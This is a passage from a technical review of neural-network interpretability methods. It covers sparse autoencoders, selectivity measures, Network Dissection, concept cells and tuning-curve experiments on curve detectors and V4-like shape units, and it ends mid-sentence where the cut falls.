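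MLP units are better candidates for probing, because of the nonlinearity. Arora and colleagues tested them by looking for circuits, small sets of units and connections that account for a behavior. They gave Llama phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured how much higher it scored "have" than "has" as the next word. To test a circuit, they replaced every activation outside it with an average value and checked whether the gap remained. A circuit of about 200 MLP units preserved almost all of the gap. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

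That result depends on the method used to pick the units. With integrated gradients, a common method for estimating each unit's contribution, learned features still gave somewhat smaller circuits. The gap closed when the researchers switched to RelP, which replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations for the given input. The test also used only four simple sentence patterns, with 40 held-out pairs for each. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits still have too many units for a person to interpret easily. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 important units and picked by hand 23 whose descriptions were especially meaningful, leaving out 234 that are also part of the explanation.

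### Learned features against random baselines

Learned features need a similar test, since a sparse autoencoder always produces a list of directions, whether or not the network uses them. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues first made artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder, each with the correct number of features and level of sparsity.

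When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance in the data. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while a related type called BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

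For real activations, they compared fully trained autoencoders with versions with random parts. In the "frozen decoder" version, the directions stayed at their random starting values. In the "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value had to stay at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) In the "frozen encoder" version, the encoder's weights stayed random. The table gives the scores for BatchTopK autoencoders on a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B.

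| Version | Variance explained | Finding a concept with one feature | Editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Chance level in the middle column is 0.50. The interpretability score measures how often a language model, given a written label for a feature, correctly predicts which texts activate it. The soft-frozen version averaged 0.88 on this score, and the fully trained version averaged 0.90.

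The soft-frozen version, which came closest to the trained ones, is less random than it sounds. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach about 0.6 with any other direction, so training can still change it substantially. Its encoder was also trained, as in the frozen-decoder version, and the encoder determines which inputs activate a feature. The frozen-encoder version is therefore the most relevant comparison for a tuning analysis, and it did clearly worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7 on interpretability.

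Still, plausible labels call for caution, because a random encoder produces so many features that have them. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict against the method.

The scores may also be unreliable. Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found that two of its measures failed badly enough that researchers should stop using them. The others varied more between repeated runs than people had assumed. A gap of only 0.02 or 0.03 between a trained and a partly random autoencoder may therefore reflect flaws in the test as much as in the trained autoencoder.

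Other results suggest that sparse autoencoders partly recover the underlying variables. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used the directions from a trained TopK autoencoder as the starting point for a slower method of finding features. The slower method began with a score of 0.87 for recovering the variables and reached 0.94 within 5 rounds. When it started from random directions, it began at 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to reach the same score.

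Defenders have also answered the charge that learned features have little practical use. The paper *AxBench* reported that even simple methods beat sparse autoencoders at steering, which means changing a model's output by adjusting its internal activity. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page on a Stanford website, points to a reply, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*. Success at steering would make a feature useful, but it wouldn't show that the model itself uses the feature's directions.

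### Massive activations

Many language models produce massive activations, which are enormous values at a few units and a few tokens, often including the first token. These values can distort both the training of a sparse autoencoder and the scores used to judge it. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along a single direction.

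The share of variance an autoencoder explains is a misleading measure of reconstruction when one direction holds most of the variance but little of the content. If 99% of the variance lies along one direction, an autoencoder that rebuilds that direction perfectly but only half of everything else still explains 99.5% of the total. In Qwen-2.5-7B, autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

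The dominant direction also makes features differ from one training run to the next. A layer's activity of (8, 0) could come from one feature with direction (1, 0) at strength 8, or from two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at strength 5, whose sideways parts cancel. TopK allows both solutions and infinitely many others, so each run can settle on a different one. Removing one of the two features leaves a large sideways error, which damages the model's predictions and makes the feature look important.

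Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much damage removing each one caused, then checked whether each had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start. In the worst-affected models, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. An experimenter who picked the most important features in those models for a tuning analysis would mostly have studied features specific to one training run.

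Delisle and Tan used a fairly simple fix. They removed the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and added it back to the output afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features with a match from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. The fix helped mainly at the top of the ranking, and across all features only 44% to 68% had a match. Autoencoders trained with the penalty on large entries mostly avoided the problem without this fix, because the penalty favours the solution with one feature, which has a total strength of 8, over the solution with two, which has a total of 10.

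### Matching the choice to the question

MLP units, recorded after the nonlinearity, are a good place to start in a language model. They need no extra training, their activations are exact, and another laboratory can look up the same unit by number. The experimenter has to expect one unit to respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and may need a description with several parts. Units in the residual stream are a weaker choice because they do only a little better than random directions.

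A direction computed from examples suits a question that the experimenter can state in advance, such as whether a layer distinguishes true statements from false ones. The direction needs testing on new examples. If a layer had 4,096 units and its activations were pure noise, the difference between the average activations for two groups of 50 inputs would separate those 100 inputs almost perfectly, but would do no better than chance on the next 100.

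Learned features are most useful when the experimenter doesn't know what to look for. They can reveal variables that few people would have thought to test, such as the number of characters so far in a line of text. Before spending time on a feature, the experimenter can train a second autoencoder from a different random start and check whether it learns a matching feature. A feature without a match may still respond consistently to some property of the input, but there is little reason to think that the feature reflects the network's own structure rather than the autoencoder's training.

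## Recording responses to natural inputs and measuring selectivity

After choosing a unit, the experimenter usually starts by recording its response to a large collection of ordinary photographs or texts. Natural inputs suit a first experiment because the experimenter can choose them without a theory of what the unit responds to. Hubel and Wiesel spent a month showing spots to cells that responded to lines, which almost any set of photographs would have included.

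The network processes each input once, and the experimenter saves each unit's activation and its position in the image or text. The position lets the experimenter crop an image to the unit's receptive field. For 5,000 units and a million images, the record has 5 billion numbers and fits on an ordinary disk. A language model with 500,000 units would produce 5 × 10¹⁴ activations from a billion tokens, or about a petabyte at two bytes each. It is then more practical to keep a histogram for each unit and a sample of inputs from each part of the histogram.

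The experimenter then looks at the inputs that activated the unit most strongly and at random samples from every band of activation, including zero. Bands of equal width work better than bands with equal numbers of inputs, because if a unit has zero activation on 90% of inputs, nine out of ten equal-sized groups contain only zeros. With text, it helps to take at most one example from each document, because collections of web pages contain many copies of the same passage.

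Small samples can miss inputs that are unrelated to the unit's apparent theme. If such inputs make up 10% of a band, a random sample of 20 has a 12% chance of including none of them, compared with about 0.5% for a sample of 50. The person labelling the inputs should also not know how strongly each one activated the unit, since it is easy to see a faint curve in a picture that is supposed to contain one.

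### Why the strongest examples mislead

Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on 0.1% of images and 0.5 on another 10%, and is silent on the rest. In a collection of a million images, 1,000 activate it strongly and 100,000 activate it weakly. The top 100 examples all come from the strong group, but that group supplies little of the unit's total activity. The mean activation is

0.001 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06,

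so the strong cases contribute only one sixth of it.

Any band's share of the expected activation is the average activation in the band times the fraction of inputs that fall in it, divided by the unit's mean activation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) proposed this weighting in *Curve Detectors* because a plain count of images gives the opposite distortion. Most images that activate a unit do so only slightly, so a count almost hides the strong responses. For the unit they studied, curves and imperfect curves supplied 55% of the expected activation.

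The choice of weighting can change the description of a unit. In the invented example, suppose that all the strong images and 20% of the weak ones show dogs. Dog images then make up 100% of the top examples and 21% of all the images that activate the unit, and they account for 33% of its expected activation.

Weighting by activation makes sense because the next layer multiplies the activation by a weight and adds it to its other inputs. A group of images therefore affects that sum, on average, in proportion to its contribution to the mean. But the next layer may ignore weak responses. Some image networks keep only the largest activation in each neighborhood (max pooling), and a later unit may need a large total before it responds at all. Squaring each activation first gives more weight to strong responses and raises the dogs' share from 33% to 84%. No single weighting is correct for every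 network, so it is best to report what the unit responds to in each band.

Noise makes weak responses the hardest to study in a brain, so a physiologist with a few hours of recording time learns mostly about strong ones. Researchers could easily report a neuron as a face cell when it fires strongly for faces but also weakly for many other things.

### When the meaning changes with the dataset

The strongest examples also depend on which inputs the experimenter collected. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this in BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT places a marker at the start of each sentence, and its last layer produces 768 numbers there that researchers often use to represent the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each number as a unit.

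In a set of 164,246 Quora questions, the sentences that activated unit 221 most were about the meaning of songs. In 58,645 passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences described historical events and began with dates. In 198,085 sentences from novels, the top sentences described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have formed a clear but wrong idea of what the unit responds to.

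To find out how common the problem was, they gave annotators sets of ten sentences. A set could contain the top ten for a unit, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences picked at random, and the annotators didn't know which. Two annotators judged each set, and both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for units, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of randomly picked sentences. Across four datasets, each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

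The comparison covered only 25 units and 33 random directions, so it could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between them. Still, Bolukbasi and colleagues recorded units in the residual stream, and the result fits the finding of de Varda and colleagues that such units do only a little better than random directions.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar activations to sentences about similar things, so they form clusters. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be close together and share a topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. Each dataset also covers its own region of the space, so the top sentences come from a different cluster in each dataset. The annotators' habits added to the effect. One recorded 40 patterns for 25 sets of sentences, while another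 recorded 23 patterns for 40 sets.

Pooling the datasets would not solve the problem. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top-ten activations from pairs of datasets, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, one dataset would fill the whole top ten of the pooled data, so it is safer to look at each dataset separately.

Another test used the whole range of activations and found some patterns that held across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five groups from lowest to highest activation and counted how often each of 915 common words appeared in each group. Within a single dataset, the frequency rose or fell steadily for 23% to 30% of the pairs of units and words, compared with 1.7% by chance. It did so in all four datasets at once for 1.9% of pairs, compared with almost none by chance. The words with the most such pairs were everyday ones such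 as "can", "is" and "that", which would be hard to notice in a list of ten sentences about songs.

The advice to use several datasets has held up better than the results for BERT. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, had already warned that their maps of an image network depended on the million photographs they sampled. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, require a description of a learned feature to make sense on a diverse dataset, which may include artificial examples meant to test it. They also describe a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. This unit would look like a citation detector if researchers tested it only on scientific papers.

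Later researchers have used the phrase "interpretability illusion" for problems other than relying on top examples from one dataset. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) is about studying a simplified version of a model in place of the original. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, applied the phrase to experiments that replace the activity along a direction. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that even good explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition.

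### Network Dissection

People can find a theme in almost any ten sentences or pictures. One remedy is to fix the list of possible themes before looking at the unit. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this for image networks, one unit at a time. They assembled a collection of pictures called Broden, in which people had marked the objects, parts, materials and textures, usually pixel by pixel. Broden also has labels for scenes and eleven colors.

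1. Run every Broden image through the network and save the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each map of activations to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold. These pixels form the unit's mask.
4. For each concept, such as "lamp", count the pixels that lie in both the mask and the labelled regions, and divide by the number that lie in either. The totals run over the whole dataset, leaving out images with no labels of the concept's type.
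5. Call the unit a detector for the concept with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

The score in step 4 is the intersection over union (IoU), which is 1 if the mask and the labels match exactly and 0 if they never overlap. Suppose the mask covers 500 pixels in total, the lamps cover 2,000, and 200 pixels are in both. The IoU is 200 / (500 + 2,000 − 200) = 0.087, so the unit counts as a lamp detector, although 60% of its mask is not on lamps and it misses 90% of the lamp pixels.

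An IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. If the mask and the concept cover equal areas, an overlap of about 8% of each is enough to reach it. But the threshold is well above chance, since a mask and a concept that each covered a random 0.5% of the pixels would have an IoU of only 0.0025. The fixed size of the mask also limits the score for concepts that cover many pixels. If black covered 15% of all pixels, a unit whose mask fell entirely on black would score only about 0.5/15 = 0.033, which is below the threshold.

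Bau and colleagues had human raters check the labels for a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that was trained to recognize places. In the last convolutional layer, the comparison covered 194 of the 256 units, leaving out those for which raters had not agreed with an earlier human description. Raters accepted the automatic label for 71% of these units and the human description for 91%. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns. The method labelled one unit "chequered", although people described it as detecting windows. It can't find a concept that is missing from its list, which is one reason later researchers have used language models to write the labels.

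The best-known result came from rotating the last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, although the rotated layer contained the same information. Individual units therefore matched human concepts much better than random directions did, the opposite of what Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. Part of the difference may be due to the nonlinearity in AlexNet, which acts on each unit separately. Judging units against a fixed list of concepts may also contribute, because it leaves less room for an annotator's imagination.

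Other comparisons showed that the detectors a network learns depend on its training task and the width of its layers. A network trained to add color to black-and-white pictures had almost no color detectors, presumably because its input contained no color. Tripling the number of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer produced detectors for more concepts, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units did not significantly increase the number of concepts detected.

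### Measuring selectivity

Researchers measure a unit's selectivity in several ways, and the same unit can score well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose a test set contains 50,000 photographs, 50 from each of 1,000 classes. A unit fires on 45 of the 50 pictures of lamps and on about 500 (1%) of the other 49,950 pictures. For simplicity, assume its activation is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise.

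| Measure | Definition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of targets that activate the unit | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate | Share of non-targets that activate the unit | 0.01 |
| Precision | Share of activating inputs that are targets | 0.08 |
| Informedness | Recall minus false-alarm rate | 0.89 |
| Area under the ROC curve | Chance that a random target activates the unit more than a random non-target does, counting ties as half | 0.945 |
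| Class selectivity index | (mean for targets − mean for others) / (sum of the two means) | 0.98 |
| Sparseness | How few inputs supply the unit's activity, from 0 to 1 | 0.99 |

The unit responds to 90% of the pictures of lamps, but only about 8% of the pictures that activate it show lamps. There are 999 pictures without a lamp for every picture with one, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than hits.

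Precision therefore depends on the mix of inputs. If the experimenter tested the same unit on 50 lamps and 50 other pictures, its precision would be about 99%. A physiologist who shows an animal equal numbers of faces and objects is running the same kind of test, and a cell with high precision in that test may still often fire for other reasons in daily life.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the experimenter lowers the threshold for counting a response. The area under the curve is 0.5 for a unit whose responses don't distinguish lamps from other things, and 1 if every lamp produces a stronger response than every non-lamp. The area doesn't depend on the proportion of lamps among the inputs, but it can be high even when there are enough false alarms to make precision low.

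The class selectivity index compares only two averages, so it can be high for a unit that misses most pictures of its preferred class. A unit that fires on 10% of lamps and 0.5% of other pictures has an index of 0.90 but an area under the curve of 0.55. Chance also inflates the index, because it uses whichever class has the highest mean. If a unit fires on 50 of the 50,000 pictures at random, at least one class must contain one of them, which gives that class a mean of at least 0.02 and the unit an index above 0.90. Choosing the class with half of the images and calculating the index with the other half avoids this error.

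Sparseness needs no target. For n inputs with activations a₁ to aₙ, a common formula is

S = (1 − A) / (1 − 1/n), where A = (mean of a)² / (mean of a²).

S is 0 if every input produces the same response and 1 if only one input produces any response. The random unit just described would score 0.999, so high sparseness doesn't show that the inputs a unit responds to have anything in common.

All these numbers summarize two distributions of activations, one for the targets and one for everything else. Another approach is to compare the distributions directly. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues do this with a score based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and largest when they don't overlap. They use the score to compare sparse autoencoder features with a language model's original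 units.

### The dispute over object detectors

The choice of measure has led researchers to opposite conclusions about the same kind of network. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reported that a network trained only to classify scenes had developed units that detect objects. They looked at the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly and called the unit a detector if more than 75% of those images shared an object. This share is the unit's precision at a very high activation threshold.

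In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several measures to 5,210 units in AlexNet, using the 721,536 photographs the network classified correctly. In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they tested had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 among their top 60 images. They also measured what share of a class's pictures activated a unit more strongly than any picture from another class. The highest share for any unit in the network was 8%.

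One unit looked like a detector for Monarch butterflies because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed Monarchs, and its class selectivity index was 0.92. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images in the collection, and another 72 did not activate the unit at all. Lowering the threshold to the point of greatest informedness, 0.82, included most of the Monarch images, but Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above that threshold were not Monarchs.

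They call this the false-alarm rate, though the term usually means the share of non-targets that activate the unit. Going by their other figures, that share was at most about 12%. The two numbers differ so much because the collection had about 580 other pictures for every Monarch. The unit separates Monarchs from other pictures fairly well, but a reader who took "99% false alarms" in the usual sense would think it was useless.

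Gale and colleagues also examined three units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in newer networks. None reached a precision of 0.75. However, Network Dissection tests whether a unit's strongest responses fall on the pixels of a bus, while Gale and colleagues tested whether the unit's response could be used to sort whole photographs into classes.

They conclude that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, but concede that this depends partly on how one defines the term. Under one fairly modest standard they suggest, a detector should respond to most of its targets, and most of its responses should be to targets. The lamp unit in the table meets only the first requirement. Their strictest measure seems too harsh, since a single mislabelled photograph can lower it sharply. Their account of the Monarch unit is more persuasive. They suggest that it responds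 to some unidentified feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. If so, no name on a list of objects would be a good label for it.

Some other networks do have selective units. Bowers and colleagues, whose work Gale and colleagues describe, trained small recurrent networks, which process items one after another and carry information forward. When the networks learned to recall a series of words, some units responded more strongly to every word containing a particular letter than to any word without it. No such units appeared when the networks learned the words one at a time. Bowers and colleagues argue that a network that must hold several words at once needs separate units for them, because overlapping patterns would blend together. The networks were tiny, though, so their size may be the real reason for the difference. A high selectivity score also doesn't show that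 a unit is important. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, cites several studies in which selectivity mattered much less for performance than neuroscientists had assumed.

### Concept cells and multimodal units

A unit that fired for one object and nothing else would resemble the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds only to a particular person, such as one's grandmother. Physiologists found the closest thing to one in patients with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, that responded to different pictures of the same person. One fired for pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and another fired for pictures of Halle Berry, including drawings, and for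 her written name.

They recorded nearly 1,000 signals from eight patients, about a third of them from well-isolated single neurons, and showed roughly 90 pictures in a session. That is enough pictures to show that a response survives large changes in the image, but it is a weak test of whether the cell responds to anything else. Suppose a cell fires for Aniston and for none of 80 pictures of other things. If those 80 were a random sample of the things a patient knows, the cell could still respond to up to 3.7% of those things, at the 95% confidence level. For a patient who knows 10,000 people, places and objects, that is 370 besides Aniston.

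Testing invariance makes this worse because it requires several pictures of each thing. If the 80 pictures show 16 things from five angles each, the upper limit rises to 17%. In a session of fixed length, testing more versions of each thing means testing fewer things.

The number of responsive neurons also makes it unlikely that each one has only a single preferred subject. If each neuron responded to just one of 10,000 things, a set of 90 pictures would include the right one for about 9 neurons in 1,000. Quian Quiroga and colleagues found responses to at least one picture in 132 of their signals. Some of the excess may come from signals that mixed several neurons, or from the choice of pictures that the patients knew especially well.

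Further tests found second preferences. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not to Aniston standing next to her former husband, Brad Pitt. *A theory of the brain* mentions a neuron that fired for both the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower, and another that fired for a spider and a snake. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a 2009 experiment that used three pictures of each subject along with the written and spoken name. One neuron responded to all five versions of Oprah Winfrey and, less strongly, to Whoopi Goldberg. Physiologists now often call these neurons concept cells. Their second preferences are usually related to the first, unlike the mixture of citations and Korean text that activated the language model's unit.

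Units in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, respond to a similar range of inputs. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) describe one that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and pictures of the word "spider". They call such units multimodal. Another responds to the color yellow and to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Of 50 units they sampled from the last convolutional layer of the model's image side, they judged 76% to be interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% uninterpretable. They based these judgments on synthesized images and on the images and words that activated each unit most strongly, so some of the 76% may also respond to other things at lower activations.

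Goh and colleagues looked at the whole range of activations for a unit that responds to Donald Trump, labelling about 650 images from different levels. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. People who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, activated the unit less strongly. Some images pushed the activation well below zero, including photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. Only four of the labelled images related to Black or gay rights, so the researchers searched the web for 20 more, which reliably had the same effect.

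Multimodal units can arise without training on images and captions together. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports them in a language model trained only on text. When the researchers converted images into a form the model could take as input, some units responded to particular things in the images.

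## Measuring tuning curves with controlled inputs

Any two photographs, or any two ordinary texts, differ in many ways at once. In the study of curve detectors in InceptionV1, for example, many of the images that activated one unit most strongly showed clocks. The unit might have responded to the round rim, the numerals or the hands. To find out which, an experimenter needs inputs that differ in one known property, such as drawn arcs with no clock around them.

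### Designing a sweep

The experimenter picks a property, such as orientation, and makes inputs that cover its range in small steps. Anything else that might affect the response is a nuisance variable, which the experimenter holds fixed or randomizes at every step. The tuning curve plots the mean activation at each step. The spread around the mean shows how much the nuisance variables matter, since the network adds no noise of its own. The experimenter then deliberately varies the nuisance variables to see whether the curve keeps its shape.

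According to *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a review of research on the retina, a flat curve means invariance to the property and a peak means selectivity for one value of it. But a curve can also be flat because the other properties were fixed at poorly chosen values. A horizontal slit had no effect on Hubel and Wiesel's cell, so varying its length would probably have given a flat curve even if length strongly affected the cell's response to vertical slits.

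Averaging can hide tuning too. Suppose a unit's activation is 8 for broad vertical and narrow horizontal stripes, and 0 for narrow vertical and broad horizontal ones. Averaged over stripe width, its activation is 4 at both orientations, so its orientation tuning curve is flat. But the standard deviation at each orientation is also 4, which shows that the activation varies with width.

*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) describes a typical procedure for 108 units in a model of the mouse's visual cortex. The researchers tested every combination of a grating's orientation, phase (where the stripes fall) and spatial frequency (how closely they are spaced). They averaged over phase and frequency to get each unit's orientation curve. They then measured the frequency curve at the best orientation, averaging over phase, and the phase curve at the best orientation and frequency. Last, they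 varied the contrast. This procedure would fail for the unit that prefers broad vertical and narrow horizontal stripes, because its orientation curve is flat and so has no best orientation.

Researchers can quickly test a network on every combination of stimulus values. A grid of 36 orientations, 8 phases, 10 frequencies and 5 contrasts has 14,400 gratings, which take 14 seconds at 1,000 images per second. At Wang and Ponce's pace, a monkey would need an hour to see them all once. A physiologist can instead find the best value of one variable and hold it fixed while varying the next. That takes only 59 gratings but can miss interactions between the variables.

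The experimenter also needs a rule for deciding which units are tuned. *TAVAE* (2026), which presents another model of the visual cortex, fitted each unit's orientation curve with a von Mises function (a bell curve that wraps around a circle) and with a constant. It called a unit orientation-selective if R², the share of variance that a fit explains, was at least 0.5 higher for the bell curve. The best constant explains none of the variance, so the bell curve had to explain at least half. Of the 1,799 units, 1,415 (79%) passed. This rule depends on the curve's shape but not its size. In a noiseless network, a unit whose activation rose smoothly from 100 to 101 and fell back would also pass, so the height of the peak is worth reporting too.

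Choosing the variable is harder to reduce to a rule. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tried to automate it in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*. They define a tuning dimension as a property of the input that accounts for much of the variation in the activations of a group of units. They recorded a layer's activations, used independent component analysis to find a few directions in them, and synthesized images for points along each direction. They first tested the method on an artificial layer of 28 filters built to differ in frequency, angle and phase, and it recovered all three. It also found the properties they expected in the first two layers of InceptionV1. But a person still has to look at the images and name what is changing, and Dey and colleagues warn that people are more likely to notice a change they already have in mind.

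### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

"Curve Detectors" (2020) focuses on ten units in layer 3b of InceptionV1, each with its own preferred orientation. It examines unit 379 most closely. This unit fires in only 11% of cases, and the frequency of activations falls roughly exponentially as their size increases. Its average activation before the ReLU is about −200, so most images leave it well below its firing threshold.

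One of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand, drawn in equal numbers from each band of activation, without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit. The strongest activations came mostly from curves like the preferred one, and weaker activations came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Straight lines and images without arcs tended to produce values near zero. Curves more than 45° from the preferred orientation produced the most negative values before the ReLU.

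Curves and imperfect curves supplied 55% of the unit's expected activation, and the researchers attribute the rest partly to faint curves that the labeller missed. After hundreds of images, he began to see afterimages of curves and could no longer trust his eyes. Tracing the activation back through the previous layer revealed subtle curves in many of the images he had labelled unrelated. By his labels, though, nearly half of the expected activation came from images without a clear curve, so it was important to test curves directly.

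The researchers first rotated photographs that activated the detectors and recorded how every unit in the family responded. Each unit had a bell-shaped tuning curve, and as a photograph turned, one unit stopped responding and another started. Rotating a photograph keeps the image fairly natural but allows few other changes, so the researchers then drew their own curves and varied the orientation and curvature together.

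The best drawings activated the units up to 24 standard deviations above their average for photographs. The activations have a long tail, so this is less extreme than it would be in a normal distribution. Each unit's best drawings had about the same orientation and curvature as its preferred synthesized image. Tighter curves activated a unit over a wider range of orientations, which makes sense because a tight curve contains more orientations than a shallow one. Color and brightness had little effect on the units, and they responded to a wide range of radii.

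Given this tolerance, and because the units even responded somewhat to straight edges, they might respond to any shape with the right orientation. As a control, the researchers drew angles, each made of two straight lines. An angle activated a unit when one of its lines ran along the tangent of the preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle resembled that curve. The researchers then rounded the corner step by step, and the highest activation rose with every step. Orientation alone therefore doesn't explain the response, although the researchers tested only one of many possible alternative shapes.

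In the drawings, changes in orientation or curvature that a person could barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. An experimenter who sweeps in coarse steps could miss these swings or mistake one of them for the unit's general preference. To check for this, the experimenter can shift each drawing slightly several times and report the spread in activation.

The researchers noticed that the ten units left large gaps in the orientations they covered. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and tested the learned features with the same kind of drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known units, while others responded to orientations in the gaps. The network therefore has directions tuned to these curves, even though no single unit in the family is tuned to them.

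One unit in the same layer responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split its responses mainly into three features, one for each curve and one for both. Gorton suspected that the feature for both was a flaw in the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty on activity. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the feature for both fell, while the maximums for the two single-curve features rose. This is consistent with a flaw, but the researcher chooses the penalty, so the result doesn't show which division the network uses. Gorton describes the work as a very early report that relies on examples.

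Gorton also found that a popular copy of InceptionV1 differed slightly from the original model in its normalization step, and that this significantly changed how it behaved. Two laboratories can therefore test different units under the same unit number unless they check that their copies of the network match.

### Shapes from monkey experiments in AlexNet

Experimenters can also show a network the same images that physiologists have shown to an animal. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) did this with AlexNet in *‘Artiphysiology’ reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*. They used 362 images of simple shapes, made from 51 silhouettes in up to eight rotations each, that Pasupathy and Connor had used in 2001 to study V4, a middle stage of the monkey's visual system. Many V4 neurons respond to a particular kind of boundary at a particular place around a shape's center, such as a sharp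 point at the upper left.

Pasupathy and Connor had described this tuning with a formula. The curvature c of each piece of the boundary runs from −1 for a sharp notch to +1 for a sharp point, and its angular position a is the direction from the center of the shape. The predicted response is

R = k × max [exp(−(c − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) × exp(−(a − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²)].

The μ's are the preferred curvature and position, the σ's set the widths of the two tuning curves, and k is a scale factor. The maximum is over all pieces of the boundary, so the predicted response depends only on the best-matching piece. For a unit that prefers a sharp point at 135° with a σ_a of 23°, moving the point to 180° cuts the predicted response to 15% of its peak.

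Pospisil and colleagues fitted this model to AlexNet's units, leaving out those that responded to too few or too many of the shapes to resemble V4 neurons. Unit 113 in the second convolutional layer preferred a sharp point at the upper left, and its responses correlated at almost 0.8 with the best-fitting model, about the same as for the best-fitted V4 neurons. From the second layer on, the median correlations were somewhat higher than V4's 0.48. However, each neuron's response to a shape had been measured only three to five times, so noise had lowered the V4 correlations. After a correction for noise, V4's median was higher than that of any layer.

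The good fits depended largely on training. In a copy of AlexNet with random weights, only about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5, and none had a correlation as high as the best units in the trained network. Shuffling each unit's responses among the shapes also eliminated the good fits, so the model could not fit arbitrary responses.

V4 neurons also keep their preferences when a shape moves within the receptive field. To measure this, Pospisil and colleagues presented the shapes at several positions and calculated

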